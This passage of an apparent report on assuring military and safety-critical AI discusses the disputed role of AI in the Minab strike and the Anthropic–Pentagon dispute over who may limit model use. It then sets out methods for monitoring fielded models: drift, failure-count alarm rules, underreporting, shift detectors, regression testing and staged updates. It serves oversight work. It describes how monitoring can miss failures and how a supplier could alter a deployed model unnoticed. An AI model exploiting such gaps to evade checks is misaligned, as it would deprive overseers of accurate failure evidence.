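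Later reports have not settled how much AI contributed to the strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the same Bloomberg investigation, but the headline overstates the finding. Officials involved in an internal review told Bloomberg that outdated imagery, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. The Pentagon still had not published that review in late October 2026, and nobody can answer the question with confidence until it does. None of these accounts establishes that Claude played any part.

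If the maps were the main cause, a test of the model alone would probably have missed the problem. A model that correctly reads an outdated record gives a wrong answer about the world, and testers who check the answer against the same record will mark it correct. Approval for this kind of use should therefore also limit the age of the underlying records. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. AI verification can help if the second system uses newer information than the first.

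### Who may limit how a model is used

Claude's place in that campaign was already in dispute when it began. The government normally chooses the limits in an approval, but Anthropic had set two of its own in its contract terms, which ruled out using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the court's opinion. Hegseth's January strategy called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and on 26 February the company refused.

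Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its products removed within 180 days. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the department also required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, which Anthropic called a contradiction.

The Pentagon holds that a supplier must not decide which lawful missions its product will support. It has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Its stated concern was control, and the president later made that concern general policy in NSPM-11, under which no company may be able to disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge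 and approval. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

Anthropic says the government punished it for refusing to remove safety limits. In its October petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling against it gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that the secretary had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

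Hegseth had used two different statutes (Anthropic, 2026, appeal brief), so two courts heard the dispute, and they reached opposite results. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in California set aside one designation, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised functions, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The ruling lets the Pentagon go on removing Claude and barring it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought on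 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so.

An official accepts the risk of one version of a system, so a supplier that can change the model afterwards can invalidate the acceptance without anyone noticing. But the supplier knows things about the model that the official does not, so the official should at least find out why the supplier has prohibited a use before overriding that limit.

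Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing one judge called the model "still unpredictable" and another called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks also apply to the models that replaced Claude. The litigation is about who may set the limits on a model's use. Whichever side wins, an official will still have to decide how often a model may fail in each use and find evidence that it stays within that rate.

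## Watching the failure rate after fielding and after updates

An official accepts a failure rate for one version of a system, under the conditions tested before it went into service. The rate can change afterwards even if nobody modifies the software. Engineers call this drift when it comes from a change in the inputs a model receives or in what counts as the right answer to them.

### Why an accepted rate expires

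The border camera described earlier, which errs far more often at night, fails on 1.9% of images when 90% of them are taken in daylight. If the daylight share falls to 60% in winter, the failure rate rises to 4.6%, even though the model's error rates by day and by night have not changed. A scratched lens, by contrast, would raise both of those error rates.

Adversaries deliberately change the inputs an AI system receives. An enemy who notices which vehicles get hit will disguise the others, so a targeting aid's early success may lead to later failures. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use.

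People also change how they rely on a system. If an aid gets 1% of its marks wrong and its operators catch 90% of the errors, one error gets through per 1,000 marks. If a year of mostly correct marks makes the operators less careful and they catch only 60%, four get through. Monitoring the aid alone would not reveal this increase, because the aid still gets 1% of its marks wrong.

Finally, the organisation may replace the model. In September 2026, Vincent reported on the US Department of Defense's fast-tracked migration of classified work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). A failure rate measured on Claude would not apply to its replacement.

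### Finding out what the right answer was

Monitoring starts with a written definition of failure that matches the one used for the target rate, including the denominator. Applying that definition is harder, because nobody has labelled the inputs the system receives in service. Salako and Muhammad describe how to do this for a driving monitor that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. Ideally, the system logs the software version, inputs, driving conditions and output for every decision. Analysts later work out the right answer using a rule they fixed in advance, which doesn't depend on the monitor's own score.

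If the monitor allowed the manoeuvre, later events usually show whether that was the right decision. If it intervened, it removed that evidence, because a car that brakes and hits nothing may have avoided a crash or braked for no reason. Analysts then have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, including how other drivers would have reacted. Their answer depends on the simulation and may be inconclusive.

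Measuring the failure rate is harder still for military systems, because a strike can destroy the evidence of what the target was, and a missile launcher that the detector missed may never be found. Random checks find few such misses. In the earlier example, the detector missed one launcher among 10,000 vehicles, and a team that rechecked 500 of the unmarked vehicles at random would have about a 5% chance of including it. Rechecking vehicles that scored just below the threshold is more efficient, but it won't find a launcher that the model scored near zero.

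Safeguards can give an earlier warning than collisions do. The depot's ten supply vehicles run a total of 20,000 hours a year, and at the target rate they would hit one person every five years. Even if that rate rose fivefold, the depot would wait a year on average for the next collision. But the detector may miss a person once in 100 hours, or about 17 times a month. The laser scanner should stop the vehicle nearly every time this happens. If the depot reviews the footage of each laser stop and counts 33 misses in a month, it knows that the detector has got worse, probably before anyone has been hurt.

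### An alarm rule

A failure count varies by chance, so a programme needs to decide in advance how high a count should prompt action. In this illustrative example, the accepted rate is one failure in 1,000 uses. In 10,000 uses there should be about 10 failures, and if they are independent, the Poisson formula gives the chance of 18 or more:

P(18 or more) = 1 − Σ e^(−10) × 10^k ÷ k!, summed from k = 0 to k = 17

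The result is about 1.4%, so it is reasonable to raise an alarm at 18 failures. The team doesn't have to wait for the 10,000th use if the 18th failure comes earlier.

The rule works much less well when people fail to report what they see.

| True failure rate | Chance of an alarm if users report every failure | Chance if they report half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | Almost none |
| 2 in 1,000 | 70% | 1.4% |
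| 3 in 1,000 | 99% | 25% |

If users report only half of the failures, a system that fails at twice its limit produces the same count as a system that meets its limit and has every failure reported. A team that knows about the underreporting can lower the alarm threshold to 11 reports, which keeps the false alarm rate at 1.4%, but it will then detect a doubled failure rate only 42% of the time. Testers can measure underreporting by inserting known errors and counting how many the users report. They should repeat this from time to time, because a falling count may only mean that users have stopped reporting failures.

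A team that applies the rule to a fresh 10,000 uses every month has a 16% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and an organisation with 50 such systems should expect about nine false alarms a year. An alarm should therefore start an investigation, beginning with the conditions in which the failures happened. If nine of the 18 failures occurred in rain, and rain accounts for a tenth of all uses, the system fails on nine in 1,000 uses in rain and one in 1,000 otherwise. Keeping it out of the rain would bring it back to the accepted rate.

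A programme needs a separate trigger for withdrawing the system. A count of 25 failures would occur by chance only about once in 20,000 such periods, so the programme could reasonably suspend the system at that point and investigate afterwards. A single failure may have to trigger withdrawal if it kills someone.

### Estimating performance by situation

Restricting a system to the conditions it handles well requires a separate failure-rate estimate for each condition. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a way to build these estimates from data collected in service, for example by running a model in shadow mode, where it receives real inputs but has no control over the system. The method divides the operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dawn, and counts successes and failures in each. If the system puts the probability of rain at 80%, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure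 count for rain and 0.2 to the failure count for dry weather.

The method gives each situation an estimated success rate and a measure of uncertainty. With the usual settings, these are:

estimate = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (trials + 2)

With no data, the estimated success rate is 50% and the uncertainty is 100%. If the first observation is a missed lorry on a foggy night, the estimate falls to 33%, not zero, and the uncertainty falls to 67%.

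Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 cycles of a detector, setting its failure rate for each of eight combinations of rain, wind and darkness. The estimated failure rates converged on the true ones, but stayed less certain in rare situations. The researchers then applied the method to a person detector, using labelled driving images.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
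|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The result in fog barely shows in the pooled figure. Herd and colleagues conclude that the result for fog at dawn or dusk would justify either restricting the detector's use in those conditions or prioritising more data and testing. There are only 22 cases, but if they are independent, a detector that finds half of such people would find five or fewer of the 22 less than 1% of the time. That is already good reason to restrict its use there while testers collect more data.

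Neither experiment was a live trial in shadow mode. The method also never discounts old observations, which is a serious weakness for monitoring. If a detector found 65% of people in its first 10,000 cases and then only 40% in the next 1,000, the estimate would still be about 63%. An alarm rule based only on recent cases would detect the change much sooner. Each added condition also multiplies the number of situations, which leaves many with hardly any data.

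### Reacting before anyone knows the answer

Counting failures takes time because someone must first establish the right answers. A shift detector avoids the wait by checking whether the inputs still resemble the training data. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) connected such a detector to a live estimate of a vehicle's safety. They simulated cars following a human-driven lead vehicle, with a neural network reading the speed-limit signs.

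Each time the network reads a sign, the shift detector compares the colours in the image with those in training images of the sign the network identified. If any of the three colour channels differs by more than chance would plausibly explain, the detector flags the reading as unreliable. The flag, the car's speed, its distance from the car in front and the quality of its sensors are then fed into a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different conditions depend on one another. The Bayesian network gives a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

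Without a flag, a car within the speed limit and at a safe distance had a 42% probability of being "fully safe" and a 4% probability of "critical ML failure". With a flag, these probabilities were 2% and 54%, and the car switched to a simpler form of cruise control. A flag can therefore change the car's behaviour within one journey, whereas an alarm rule may take weeks.

But the evidence is thin. Arshadizadeh and colleagues focused on images that the network had misread, so they did not measure how often the detector would flag ordinary signs. In two of the eight flagged cases they list, the network had read the sign correctly, and they acknowledge that the detector sometimes misses errors. The jump to 54% also depends on probabilities in the Bayesian network that they did not check against real accidents. A flag is better treated as a reason to be careful than counted as a failure, because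 models can read unfamiliar images correctly and still make mistakes on familiar ones.

### How much evidence survives an update

Retraining may fix the problem that monitoring found, but it produces an untested model. Discarding all the evidence from the old version would be wasteful if there is good reason to think the new one is no worse. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how far an old system's failure history can support claims about its successor.

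The amount of earlier evidence that carries over to new conditions can be surprisingly small. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven through a winter without a failure and now has to drive in summer. The assessor wants to show that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios, and is initially 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is below one in 10,000. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios but only 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is also 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter.

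After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84% confident of the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 90%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving would add less and less because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse.

That example changes the season but not the software, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Zhao and colleagues' calculation for two cities also covers two versions of a car's software, so an assessor who is 80% sure that the new version is safer may still need it to drive more miles than the old one did.

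Regression tests are a cheaper way to build that confidence. Engineers run the new model on the old test data and compare the answers case by case, since a lower error total can hide new errors. Suppose the old model got 100 of 10,000 images wrong and the new one gets 80 wrong. If the two models share only 50 errors, the new model fails on 30 images that the old one got right. Operators may have learned to watch for the old errors, but they won't expect these new ones.

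Engineers should also compare each version with the one the official originally accepted. If they compare it only with the previous version and allow a 10% higher failure rate each time, ten updates could multiply the rate by 2.6.

Staged release, in which a few vehicles get an update before the rest, limits the harm from whatever the tests missed. Suppose 100 vehicles each use a model 100 times a day, and an update raises its failure rate from one to five in 1,000 uses. If the team needs four days to collect and check the reports, updating the whole fleet at once would result in about 200 failures in that time. Updating only five vehicles would result in about 10, where two would be normal, and an alarm set to go off at six failures would do so 93% of the time. But the first vehicles must work in conditions like those of the rest, and 2,000 uses are far too few to reveal a one-in-a-million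 failure.

### The 30-day goal

In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War set a goal of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The department argued that frontier models improve so quickly that troops should not be using ones that are months old. Slow updates also do harm, because the old model's errors continue until it is replaced.

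Whether 30 days is enough depends on how the programme runs its tests. The no-entry sign detector needs 15,000 approaches without a miss, which takes 7,500 flights, or 250 a day for 30 days. If engineers have already recorded 15,000 approaches, a computer could probably run a new model on them in a few days. The recordings must still resemble current conditions, and the developers must not have trained the model on them.

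Recordings are much less useful for an agent that flies an aircraft, because they show what the old agent saw on its own path, and the new agent might have taken a different one. They don't solve the problem for language models either, because someone has to check each new answer. Checking 15,000 answers at ten minutes each takes 2,500 hours, about a month's work for 15 people.

The goal of deploying a new model within 30 days is therefore realistic for detectors with a good library of recordings, and for tasks where errors do little harm. Elsewhere, a programme that deploys this quickly will usually be trusting the supplier. It could rely less on that trust by running the new model in shadow mode while the old one stays in control.

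Deployment has been slower in practice so far. *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (Forecast International, 2026) contrasts the goal with the 18 months that Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available in its Top Secret government cloud. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join GenAI.mil, the department's portal for generative AI. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) gave a date that then slipped, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both products went live on 31 August. These were new products, and updates to an approved product may go faster. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that months of security testing came before the launch. Security tests check whether a product protects the department's data, not how often its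 answers are wrong.

### Buying continuing assurance

Monitoring and retesting cost money for as long as a system is in service, so the contract has to cover them. The UK's JSP 936 requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" and to continue assurance whenever they modify a model. CSIS finds that the Ministry of Defence has not turned these duties into concrete contract terms. Contracts too often make the work optional, and a supplier has little reason to do it unpaid.

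The ministry may also lack the rights it needs to do the work itself. Its standard contract conditions cover patents, designs and technical documents but were not written with training data or model weights in mind. A team without access to either may be unable to retrain a model or find out why it got worse. Meanwhile, software and AI have gone through a three-month buying route since April 2026, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million used to take 6.5 years on average.

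CSIS recommends that every AI contract include a protected budget for monitoring and retraining, and that there be independent firms the ministry could pay to check systems in service. It also recommends that contracts state in advance what prompts a decision on retraining, such as signs of drift or incident reports from operators, and who makes that decision. An alarm rule like the one above would work well as one of these prompts, because both sides would have already agreed on the number.

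CSIS wants a faster approval route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data for the same conditions of use. New architectures, new conditions and changes in risk would still go through full approval. The European Defence Agency similarly noted in 2025 that defence needs updates too often to repeat the full process each time. The distinction is practical, but retraining can change any of a model's answers, so even a routine update could raise its failure rate. The fast route would be safer if updates had to pass a regression test to qualify.

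Two US senators have proposed a bill that would use contracts to get more information from AI suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report security incidents within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the issue is material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information they had supplied was still accurate. These reports could warn an official about a flaw that another customer had already found. But as described, the bill does not require suppliers to report how often their models fail at the Department of Defense's own tasks, so the department would still have to count those failures itself.
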